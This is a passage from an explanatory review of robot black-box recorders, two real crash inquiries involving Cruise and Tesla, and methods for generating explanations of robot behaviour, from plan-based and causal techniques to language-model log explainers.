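Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project also set out to test how people would use such a record. Its researchers began with an invented case, which Winfield and colleagues worked through on paper in 2020. Rose, an older woman with a care robot, falls while reaching into a high cupboard, and the robot raises no alarm. The robot's log has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

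The rest of the explanation comes from people. Rose remembers climbing on a chair. The cleaner mentions wiping the robot with disinfectant, which probably damaged the sensors. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to report it, and recommend a backup connection and an alert that goes to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose. The researchers made up both the accident and the evidence, so the case shows how an investigation might go but doesn't test whether the recorder works.

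*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the same story to study witnesses. In 22 video calls during the pandemic, members of the public played a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor, and then recalled what they had seen. The researchers wanted to learn how log data could best supplement such testimony.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a more realistic trial in Bristol in February 2024, which they describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. It involved volunteers and a working exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer's arms to lift. The black box stored twelve values once a second. Six were readings from muscle-activity sensors and the decisions based on them, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of the two elbow joints.

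In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker, scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and says that Paul used the machine's strength to push him. Paul denies it and later goes back to work alone. A box falls on his face, and colleagues find him unconscious. Two investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and then read the log.

They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that he hadn't. But they had little confidence in that conclusion because an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder. The log's readings were also a second apart, so they could have missed most of a quick shove.

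They were much surer about the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had planned the power cut. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence, but also report that a row of zeros could mean the recorder was faulty. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

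The investigators had trouble interpreting the data. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they wanted a tool that could plot values over time or replay the events. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. But they also thought reading it first was risky, because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

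This is useful practical experience but weak evidence of how much a black box helps, because no second team worked without the log. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also helped write the project's 2020 framework for investigating robot accidents.

### Two road-vehicle inquiries

Real inquiries add a difficulty that the staged ones left out, which is that the company under investigation may control the record.

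On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a pedestrian and put her in the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her too and dragged her 20 feet. The engineering consultancy Exponent later found three errors, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's software had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the vehicle had hit her, and where the vehicle itself was. Because of these errors, which no bystander could have seen, the taxi drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

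Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to the law firm that investigated the company's conduct, Cruise tried to send regulators the whole video, but internet problems let only part of it through (Electrek, 2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

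Cruise later admitted to giving the federal road safety agency a false report intended to influence its investigation, as prosecutors announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000. The report left out key details of the crash, according to Claims Journal (2024).

Outsiders still know the case mainly through documents that the company paid for. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the law firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024) based a safety analysis of the crash on the same report and a redacted version of Exponent's findings.

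The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Miami in 2025, depended partly on a record that the plaintiffs could not get. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked truck and a young couple standing beside it in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away to pick up a phone.

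Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a single file of its sensor video and other data and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). The deleted copy was still on the chip because the car had only marked it for deletion, Thadani and Siddiqui explain in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months later, a technician returned some data and said they were corrupted. For years Tesla said it did not have the file.

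In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker, who found the file within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory. Tesla had suggested switching the computer on, but he opposed this because it could trigger updates that might destroy the evidence. Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, though testimony from its own Autopilot team suggested that somebody had probably deleted that copy. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

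The file showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and had planned a path straight through the truck. Both sides welcomed this evidence. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver, while Tesla argued that the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The file established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was responsible. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered the company to pay $243 million. Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

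### Objections to recording

A home robot that keeps images and sound is also a surveillance device. It records visitors who never agreed to be recorded, and a care robot records people when they are ill or undressed. The robot could store only the message "door closed" and delete the picture, but then nobody could check whether the message was true. Overwriting old recordings helps more because it limits how far back anyone can look. The maker can also encrypt the images so that they can be read only after an accident.

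The draft standard does not cover who may read the logs or for what purpose. Winfield and colleagues note that information gathered in major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. This makes witnesses more willing to talk, and a similar rule for robots would reassure people who don't want a robot's recordings used against them. But the families in Miami needed the car's record to support a legal claim. A rule that reserved robot logs for safety investigators would need an exception for people the robot has injured.

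A sparse log does not need much storage. The draft's example records a 307,200-byte camera image every ten seconds, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. The draft stores images as text, which doubles this, but a cheap 64-gigabyte memory card would still hold about twelve days. The greater risk is that a robot left running after an accident will overwrite the evidence. A recorder therefore needs a way to freeze its contents, which the draft does not specify.

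Tampering is harder to deal with. The draft's checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, and anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum to match. A stronger method is to include in each record a cryptographic code computed from the previous record. Changing an old record then means recomputing every later code, and an outsider who has kept a copy of the latest code will see that it no longer matches. This would not have helped much in Miami, where the plaintiffs complained that they could not get the file at all. A second copy held by someone other than the manufacturer would have been more useful.

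The most difficult objection is that a recorded reason may not be what caused the action. "Obstacle detected" is a good entry when a programmed rule checks for obstacles and then turns the wheels. A neural network may have no such rule, but the reason field accepts any text, so a manufacturer could fill it with a sentence from a language model. In the log, that sentence would look just like the condition of a real rule. A log should at least identify the program that wrote each reason.

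An engineer can rerun a network's decision only if the recorder keeps the exact images and instruction the network received, its output, any random numbers it used, and the version of the network. The draft can hold some of this, but its single meta data record has only an optional version number for the robot as a whole, which is little help if the software changed during the week before the accident. One image every ten seconds is also far too few for a network that receives ten a second. Keeping every image would take a hundred times the space, more than 250 gigabytes a day even without the text encoding. A practical compromise is to keep everything for the last few minutes and a sparser record for the days before.

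## Computing an explanation from the robot's plan, rules or past behaviour

A log may contain thousands of entries for the minute when the robot drove to the dishwasher, but the owner needs to hear about only one or two of them. Researchers have devised several procedures that select or calculate an answer in a fixed series of steps, each of which an engineer can check. All of them require somebody to describe the robot's actions or surroundings in named facts beforehand. Because the procedures use different facts, they would give the owner quite different answers.

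### The conditions behind an intention

Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot chooses its actions from a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it, and a body that lists actions and smaller plans. In the dishwasher example, the robot's current intention, or adopted plan, is openDishwasherIfNeeded. Its condition is dishwasherDoor(closed), and its body is navigateTo(dishwasher) followed by openDoor(dishwasher). This intention is part of a larger one, storeUsedCup.

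To explain an action, Wang and colleagues' program gathers the conditions of the current intention and of every intention above it into one set, Γ. It then goes through the current plan, starting from the puzzling action, until it finds an action that would change something in Γ. The explanation consists of Γ and the actions up to that point. For the drive to the dishwasher, this works as follows:

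1. The current intention contributes dishwasherDoor(closed) to Γ. Suppose that storeUsedCup contributes one more condition, that there is a used cup on the table.
2. The program checks navigateTo(dishwasher). This action changes only the robot's position, which isn't in Γ, so the program moves on.
3. The program checks openDoor(dishwasher). This action makes dishwasherDoor(closed) false, so the program stops.
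4. The output is the two conditions and the two actions.

In words, the robot could say, "There is a used cup on the table and the dishwasher is closed, so I am going to the dishwasher to open it." The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its text because it gathers only the conditions of the intentions above the current one. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, the robot's answer would leave out its most informative part, that the dishwasher is closed.

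The sentence is true, but it doesn't mention the robot's hands, so it doesn't tell an owner why the robot didn't fetch the cups first. The program checks the conditions of plans and the effects of actions, but not the preconditions of actions, where a rule about the gripper being empty would be.

The program also cannot choose among the conditions. If the intention is five levels deep, the owner hears the conditions from all five, although people in Wang and colleagues' survey preferred a few key facts to a long list. But the procedure takes almost no computation, and the explanation is faithful by construction, since the robot checked these conditions when it adopted its intentions.

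### Replanning with the alternative the user expected

A robot with a planner can respond more directly to what the owner expected, by working out how the job would have gone that way. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It works from a model, which lists the available actions with their preconditions, effects and durations. The model also contains the starting situation, the goal and a measure for comparing plans, such as total time.

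Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer the question "why A rather than B?" by adding a constraint that forces B into the plan and running the planner again. Another program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model. The user sees the two plans side by side with their costs, and can ask a further question about either one.

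The running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets and the job takes 20.003 units of time. But Tom passes shelf 6 early on, where the second pallet is, so a user may well ask why Tom doesn't load it. To get a plan in which Tom does, the procedure adds a new fact to the model, that Tom has loaded this pallet at shelf 6. The fact is false at the start, only the loading action can make it true, and the goal now includes it, so any plan that reaches the goal must contain that action. The planner finds one that takes 23.502 units.

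So Tom's help would make the job about 3.5 units slower, and the user has to compare the details of the plans to find out why. In the new plan, Tom first has to drive on to shelf 1, prepare it and come back for the pallet, because a robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. Meanwhile, Jerry has to wait for shelf 6 to become free.

In the kitchen, the owner might ask why the robot didn't pick up the cups before it opened the dishwasher. The answer depends on the costs, as this invented example shows:

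| Plan | If every action costs 1 | If distance matters |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's: drive to the dishwasher, open it, drive to the table, pick up the cups, drive back, load them | 6 | 12 |
| The owner's: drive to the table, pick up the cups, drive to the dishwasher, put them on the worktop, open the door, pick them up again, load them | 7 | 9 |

In the last column, the robot starts 1 unit from the table and 3 units from the dishwasher, which are 3 units apart. Every action other than driving still costs 1. The owner expected the robot to go to the table because the table was nearer, and with these costs the owner's plan is better.

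This happens in practice, because planners often settle for a good plan when finding the best one would take too long. Krarup and colleagues tested their method on 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard planning problems. For the harder problems, many of the questions led to a better plan than the original. The method can therefore expose a poor decision as well as justify a good one, which is useful to an engineer.

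The median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds for each of the 12 problems, although one question added 117 seconds. In 86 of the 840 cases, the planner found no plan within the three minutes allowed (six for the slowest problem). The user then can't tell whether the alternative is impossible or the planner ran out of time.

The planner's failures to find a plan were most common for a type of question that people often ask. Krarup and colleagues had 15 participants question plans for three scenarios that they already understood well. Of the 168 questions they asked, 157 were "why" questions, and the most common type, with 75, asked why an action was in the plan at all. To answer, the planner has to find a plan without that action, and in the performance test it failed to do so in 30 of 120 attempts. Some of those attempts may have failed because the goal could not be reached without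 the action.

The share of "why" questions is far higher here than among Wachowiak and colleagues' household participants, where it was only about a tenth. People who know how a planner represents a problem seem to ask different questions from people who have watched a robot do household tasks. Krarup and colleagues' method also requires users to phrase their questions in terms of the model's actions and objects, which suits an engineer or a trained operator better than a visitor.

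A planner can also satisfy the constraint without answering the user's question. When a user asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan had Tom prepare it and then carry on as before, with no one using the shelf. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter constraint that required the action to contribute to the goal. The planner met it by having Tom put a pallet on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again. This plan took 29.003 units, but it does little to show whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

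It is also debatable whether these explanations are faithful. In the model, the owner's plan does cost 7 and the robot's 6, but the planner may never have considered the owner's plan when it chose. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process. The explanations justify the plan, which is probably enough for most owners, but an engineer who wants to know why the planner overlooked a better plan has to examine the search.

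### Correcting the user's idea of the robot

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier systems for explaining plans only in terms of the robot's own model, which they call a soliloquy. Such explanations work for an expert who knows the model. Other people have their own idea of what the robot can do, so a plan that is sensible in the robot's model may look foolish to them. The researchers propose that an explanation should correct that idea only as far as people need to make sense of the plan.

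Their definition treats a model as a set of separate statements, such as "opening the door requires an empty gripper". Let *M*ᴿ be the robot's model and *M*ᴴ the user's idea of it. For a plan π, *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of π in model *M*, or infinity if the plan doesn't work there, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The problem arises when

- *C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ), so the plan is the best one in the robot's model, but
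- *C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ), so the user can think of a better one.

An explanation is a set of corrections to *M*ᴴ. Each correction adds a statement from the robot's model or deletes one that isn't in it. The explanation is complete when *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′), where *M*′ is the corrected model, so the user can no longer think of a better plan. The minimally complete explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections.

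Suppose that the owner believes the dishwasher is already open and doesn't know that the robot needs an empty gripper to open it. Every action costs 1, and opening an open door just wastes a step. The robot's plan then costs 6 whatever the owner believes, and the possible explanations compare as follows:

| What the robot tells the owner | Cheapest plan in the owner's mind | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fetch the cups and load them | 4 |
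| The door is closed | fetch the cups, open the door while holding them, load them | 5 |
| Opening the door needs an empty gripper | fetch the cups and load them | 4 |
| Both facts | the robot's own plan | 6 |

The minimally complete explanation is that the dishwasher is closed and the robot can't open it while holding cups, since neither fact is enough by itself. An owner who already knew the door was closed would need only the second fact.

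In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives. A user who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and sees no reason for the tucking. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct the misunderstanding.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later finds out that the Fetch must also crouch before driving, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the body too, the robot's plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which no later correction can undo. For the Fetch, it tells the user that tucking lowers the body and that driving requires a lowered body. It doesn't mention that the arm must be tucked. Given these two facts, tucking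 takes no more steps than crouching, so the plan counts as optimal, which satisfies the definition. A user who relied on this explanation might make the robot crouch with its arm still out.

The computation can be slow. With *k* differences between the two models, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of corrections, or 1,024 for ten differences. The program has to solve a planning problem for each set it tests. In one test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, almost two hours, with ten. Another problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds. The number of combinations still doubles with every added difference, although computers and planners have improved since 2017. The explanations were often short. In tests with a simulated planetary rover, one or two corrections out of ten were enough.

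The method's greatest weakness is that the robot needs to know *M*ᴴ. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user's model is available in the same format as the robot's, and that the user can plan as well as the robot can. Real owners don't think in lists of preconditions, so the robot would have to infer their beliefs from what they say and do. If it guesses wrongly, it corrects a mistake the owner never made and fails to correct the real one.

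There may also be several smallest explanations. The definition treats them as equivalent, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still uses the definition, describing an explanation as an update that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in the user's mind as well. Every correction must agree with the robot's model, which keeps the explanation honest, but a designer could remove this requirement.

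### Behaviour trees and causal models

Many robots follow a behaviour tree instead of planning from scratch. This is a branching diagram in which programmers arrange the robot's possible actions, and the robot runs through it repeatedly. Each run starts with a signal, called a tick, that passes from the top of the tree to the ends of the branches, where there are conditions to check and actions to carry out. Each condition or action returns success or failure, and an action may also return that it is still running.

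Two kinds of branching point control the order. A sequence goes through its branches from left to right and stops as soon as one of them doesn't succeed. A fallback also goes from left to right, but stops as soon as one of them doesn't fail. A tree for the dishwasher job might look like this:

- Sequence: load the cups
  - Fallback: get the door open
    - Condition: is the door open?
    - Action: go and open the door
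  - Action: fetch the cups
  - Action: put the cups in the dishwasher

If the door is open, the condition succeeds, the fallback stops there, and the robot fetches the cups. If the door is closed, the condition fails and the robot goes to open it. While that action is running, the sequence doesn't move on to fetching the cups.

Earlier methods for behaviour trees answer "why are you doing this?" by naming a point higher up in the tree, much as SHRDLU answered with the goal one step up. These methods can't explain why the robot did *not* do something. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) answer such questions by changing the past in a model and computing what would have followed.

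They first convert the tree into a causal model, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Every point in the tree gets one variable for whether it ran and another for the result it returned. Actions that can choose between options also get a variable for the choice. Many of the arrows come from the shape of the tree. For example, the door-opening action runs only if the condition before it fails. A programmer has to supply the rest, including which facts each action reads or changes and how facts about the world influence one another. A fact that changes during a tick gets a separate variable for each stage, so the model can distinguish the door's state before the action from its state afterwards.

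The robot also records every change as it works. When a user asks "why A and not B?", the program restores the values from the moment in question and finds everything that could have influenced A. It changes one variable at a time, recomputes the consequences and checks whether B results. Each change that produces B is an explanation. If no single change does, the program tries pairs, then larger groups, up to a set limit.

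Suppose the owner asks why the robot opened the door instead of leaving it alone. The program changes "door closed" to "door open" and recomputes. The condition now succeeds, so the fallback stops before reaching the action. The robot can therefore say, "I opened the door because it was closed. If it had been open, I would not have done so."

The same search finds four more answers: the condition failed, the condition ran, the fallback ran, and the whole tree ran. Changing any of these would also have kept the robot from opening the door, but they describe the program's internal workings, which no owner would want to hear about. An engineer who suspects a fault in the condition might want the first answer.

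None of the answers mentions full hands. The programmer put the door before the cups in the tree, and the order isn't one of the variables the search can change. The reason for the order may exist only in the programmer's memory or in a design document.

Users can ask follow-up questions. If the robot answers that the door was closed, the owner can ask why, and the program can continue the search in an earlier tick, hence "temporal" in the title. It might find that the robot itself closed the door after the previous load.

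Love and colleagues tested the method in simulation. They ran a tree, changed one fact about the starting situation and ran it again. When the behaviour differed, they had the program explain the first difference and checked whether the changed fact was among its answers. With randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 changes affected the behaviour, and the program found the changed fact every time, in under 0.4 seconds.

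A second test used a more realistic tree with 33 points, for a robot that leads people through a memory exercise. The users were simulated and could be inattentive or frustrated, for example. The program again found the cause in all 196 cases where the behaviour differed, and took at most 1.3 seconds.

This perfect score is unsurprising if the causal model is right, because the program searches every single change, and one of them restores the original starting situation, in which the robot is already known to behave differently. The test confirms that the software works as designed, but it can't show that the designer's model matches a real kitchen.

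The score also counts a success if the right fact appears anywhere among the answers. For the memory exercise, the program gave about ten answers on average and as many as 37. Love and colleagues accept that somebody has to narrow these down, and they haven't yet tested the explanations on people.

They compared their program with two language models that received the same information. The better one, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, found the responsible fact in about half the runs. The smaller Phi-4 did so in 6% to 20% of runs and often cited variables that didn't exist. Both models were small and far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current language models can do. The causal program still has the advantage that its answers can refer only to variables in its causal model.

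The main restriction is that the same situation must always lead to the same result. Real robots can break this rule because grippers slip and cameras misread things. Even in the simulated memory exercise, Love and colleagues had to use the same random numbers in every run to get repeatable results. Missing knowledge is also a problem. If the programmer forgets to record that an action changes the door, the search will never name that action as the reason the door is open.

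In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) use Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation" to review this kind of work. A robot on the lowest rung notices regularities, one on the middle rung can predict what its actions will do, and one on the top rung can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Most of the methods they review are on the middle rung, and far fewer can explain a plan the robot did not carry out. The review appeared in October 2026, but its count of publications ends in January 2024, so it is a better guide to the range of approaches than to the latest results.

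One approach in the review explains failures, which are often what people most want to understand. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro let a robot learn a causal network from simulated attempts at a task and then used it on real robots. To explain a failure, their program looks for the most similar situation in which the attempt would have succeeded. For a dropped cup, the explanation might be that the gripper was too far to the left. With this method, nobody has to write the causal network by hand, but the explanations depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces how real cups fall.

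Marfil and colleagues also describe an imagined case in which a robot has to work out what went wrong. It is carrying a box on a tray when it hits a pothole it hadn't detected, and the box falls off. The robot could simulate the event internally with different possible causes and keep the one that best reproduces the jolt its sensors recorded. Many problems are still unsolved, such as converting a stream of sensor readings into a named event like "pothole".

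### Describing a learned controller from its behaviour

A controller that has learned by trial and error may have no conditions, plan or tree to consult, but an engineer can still watch what it does. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, present algorithms that use observations of a controller to describe its behaviour and answer questions from the people who work with the robot. They apply the algorithms to hand-written rules, reinforcement learning that stores its results in a table, and reinforcement learning with a neural network.

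A programmer first chooses true-or-false conditions that people can understand and a phrase to express each one. The program then collects the situations in which the controller took a certain action and those in which it did something else. Finally, it looks for the shortest logical description that fits every situation in the first group and none in the second.

Suppose that a controller has learned the dishwasher job, and the owner asks when it drives to the dishwasher. Three facts give eight possible situations:

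| Door closed? | Holding cups? | Cups on the table? | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | dishwasher |
| yes | yes | no | dishwasher |
| yes | no | yes | dishwasher |
| yes | no | no | dishwasher |
| no | yes | yes | dishwasher |
| no | yes | no | dishwasher |
| no | no | yes | table |
| no | no | no | nowhere |

Listing all six situations that lead to the dishwasher would be complete but tedious to listen to. The program shortens the list by merging rows that differ in only one fact. The top two rows differ only in whether there are cups on the table, so that fact doesn't matter there, and they merge into "door closed and holding cups". The next two merge into "door closed and not holding cups". These two results differ only in whether the robot is holding cups, so they merge into "door closed". In the same way, the four rows in which the robot is holding cups merge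 into "holding cups". Together, the two descriptions cover all six rows and neither of the other two.

The robot can now say, "I drive to the dishwasher when its door is closed or when I am holding cups." This explanation also helps the owner find a fault. The rule doesn't depend on whether there are cups on the table, so the robot will go to the dishwasher even when there is nothing to wash. Hayes and Shah wanted their system to help non-experts diagnose such faults.

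The program can also use the rule to answer a question about a single moment. If the owner asks why the robot isn't going to the dishwasher now, the program can compare the current situation with the rule and report that the door is open and the robot's hands are empty.

The quality of the description depends on what the program has observed. Suppose the robot has never been in the situation in the fourth row, with a closed door and no cups anywhere. If the program can assume either that the robot would go to the dishwasher or that it would not, it will produce the same short rule as before. If it must assume that the robot would not go, the rule becomes "when I am holding cups, or when the door is closed and there are cups on the table". Both rules fit everything the robot has done, but they predict different actions in the situation that would reveal the fault. The engineer has to put the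 robot in that situation, or simulate it, to find out which rule is right.

The number of situations doubles with each added yes-or-no fact, so 20 facts give more than a million. A more serious problem is that the controller may be responding to something that isn't among these facts. Perhaps the kitchen light was always off during training when the door was closed, and the network learned to react to the darkness. "Door closed" would then describe its past behaviour perfectly but give the wrong cause. The error would show only when somebody closed the door with the light on.

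Gjærum and colleagues, whose work Marfil and colleagues review, reduce this risk by taking part of the explanation from the controller itself. They train a simpler model, a decision tree with linear formulas at the ends of its branches, to imitate a controller that people can't interpret. They use the tree to find a situation in which the controller is expected to act differently, then run the real controller on that situation to see what it does. The alternative action given in the explanation is therefore an actual output of the controller. Marfil and colleagues consider the method suitable only for low-level controllers, because its explanations are about individual control signals, such as a change of 0.2 in the steering command, which would mean little to the owner of a kitchen robot.

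### Choosing between the methods

The methods need different preparation, and their answers are faithful to different things:

| Method | What people must supply | Work for each question | What the answer reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions behind an intention | plans with named conditions and effects | one pass through a plan | conditions the program really checked |
| Replanning | a complete planning model | another run of the planner | costs in the model, not the planner's search |
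| Model reconciliation | a planning model and the user's idea of it | up to 2ᵏ planning problems for *k* differences | costs in the two models |
| Behaviour-tree counterfactuals | the tree and a causal model of the surroundings | about a second in tests | the tree, if the causal model is correct |
| Shortest description | yes-or-no facts and observed behaviour | up to 2ⁿ situations for *n* facts | past behaviour, not its cause |

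None of the first four methods can catch a camera error, because each of them takes the robot's stored facts as given.

Replanning is probably the most practical choice for a robot that already has a planner, because it needs no new model and can show that the user was right. Model reconciliation gives a better explanation when the robot's guess about the user is good. A designer could combine the two methods by using plan costs to establish that the robot's plan is better, then searching for the rule that makes it better.

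None of these methods transfers directly to a vision-language-action model, which has no list of conditions to gather, no tree to convert, and no preconditions or costs for a planner to work with. An engineer could write a planning model of the kitchen and use it to justify what the network did. But the network never used that model, so the explanation might be plausible without being faithful.

Hayes and Shah's method comes closest, since it needs only behaviour, and they applied it to neural networks. But a vision-language-action model produces a stream of small arm and wheel movements, and somebody has to decide which of them count as "going to the dishwasher". A camera image also has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the programmer would have to guess which facts about it matter. The network may not divide up the kitchen as people do.

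Searching for counterfactuals is similarly difficult. In a causal model, changing "door closed" to "door open" means changing one value, but for the network, someone has to produce a convincing picture of the same kitchen with only the door changed. If the edit also brightens the floor, the engineer can't tell which change made the robot turn towards the table.

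## Language models that turn the robot's records into answers

A language model can answer a question like "What took you so long?" by searching the robot's log and putting what it finds into ordinary sentences. A procedure that works through a plan or a behaviour tree can't answer it, because the owner hasn't specified an action or an alternative. Using a language model also means that programmers don't have to prepare a phrase for each fact. But the model can describe something that never happened just as fluently, and the owner can't tell from hearing the answer whether it is true.

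### From the log to a sentence

Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) applied retrieval-augmented generation to robot logs in *Explaining Autonomy*. A program looks up the relevant text, and a language model writes an answer from it. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of a closely related system. That system runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages.

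1. The robot saves its programs' messages to a file. They include its position, planned path, speed commands and laser readings, and the status of each point in its behaviour tree.
2. A filter discards messages that are no use for an explanation and connects those that belong together.
3. A program cuts the remaining text into short passages, and a model converts each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
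4. When the user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's.
5. The program combines these passages with the question, and a language model writes the answer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine. For two lists *a* and *b*, it is *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Why did you go to the dishwasher?" becomes (1, 2) and a log entry about the closed door becomes (2, 3). Their similarity is (1×2 + 2×3) / (√5 × √13), or about 0.99. An entry about the battery becomes (3, −1) and scores only 0.14, so the system doesn't pass it to the language model.

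Retrieval is necessary because a robot logs far more messages than a language model can usefully process at once. But it selects entries that are similar in meaning to the question, so it can miss the cause of a problem. If the cups never arrived because a motor overheated, the entry about motor temperature may be so unlike "Where are my cups?" that it isn't retrieved, and the model has to answer without it.

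Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tried their system on a navigation test from the European Robotics League, a robotics competition, and asked technical users to judge the explanations in a questionnaire. Those users' judgements can't show whether a non-expert would understand the answers. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga reports that models given these logs often fail to produce consistently good answers, and proposes training them further.

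Fernández-Becerra and colleagues also protect the log against tampering. The robot links its messages in a chain of cryptographic codes and publishes the codes on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where nobody can replace them unnoticed. To limit the cost, it can include only some messages, such as every tenth one of a given kind. The answers can still be wrong, because a language model can misread an intact log.

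### Adding images and sound

A robot that drops a pot may not log a message about it, even though its camera and microphone record the fall. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts such recordings into text that a language model can process.

The program turns each camera image into a list of objects, their states and their positions, such as "pot is inside robot gripper". Fixed rules determine the positions. For example, one object counts as inside another if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outline. A sound-recognition model labels each noise with the best match from a list. The program keeps only the moments when something changed or a step of the plan ended, and writes a short text for each.

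The program then goes through the robot's plan in order and asks GPT-4 whether each step succeeded. The first time GPT-4 answers "no", the program gives it the events up to that moment and asks for the cause. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the program asks what was wrong with the plan.

In one simulated run, the robot was supposed to boil water. At 00:44 it tried to put the pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The robot's record for 00:36 included the sound of something dropping. From these records, the language model generated the explanation that the robot had dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

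Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, for which a person steered a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Human evaluators decided whether each explanation was correct and informative. When the plan was at fault, 84.2% of explanations passed in simulation and 78.6% in the toy kitchen. The next table covers failures that happened while the robot was carrying out a plan:

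| Version | Correct in simulation | Correct in the toy kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 68.8% |
| Without sound | not reported | 50.0% |
| Only the situation at the end of each step | 76.7% | 56.3% |
| One general question instead of step-by-step checks | 46.5% | 43.8% |
| A language model writes the summary | 55.8% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary image captions | not reported | 6.3% |

The last column is based on only 16 failures, so a single explanation changes a score by about six points. The simulation was also easier because it gave the program the true identity and state of every object.

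The low scores for summaries written by a language model suggest that any system that condenses a log before explaining it can lose details the explanation needs. In one case, a robot failed to pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. The model's summary included the empty gripper but left out the fridge, so the explanation could not include the cause.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped a second program correct the failures. In simulation, the program completed 79.1% of the tasks that had failed during execution when it had the explanations, compared with 41.9% without them. This is stronger evidence than the evaluators' verdicts, because an explanation that gave the wrong cause would rarely lead to a successful correction.

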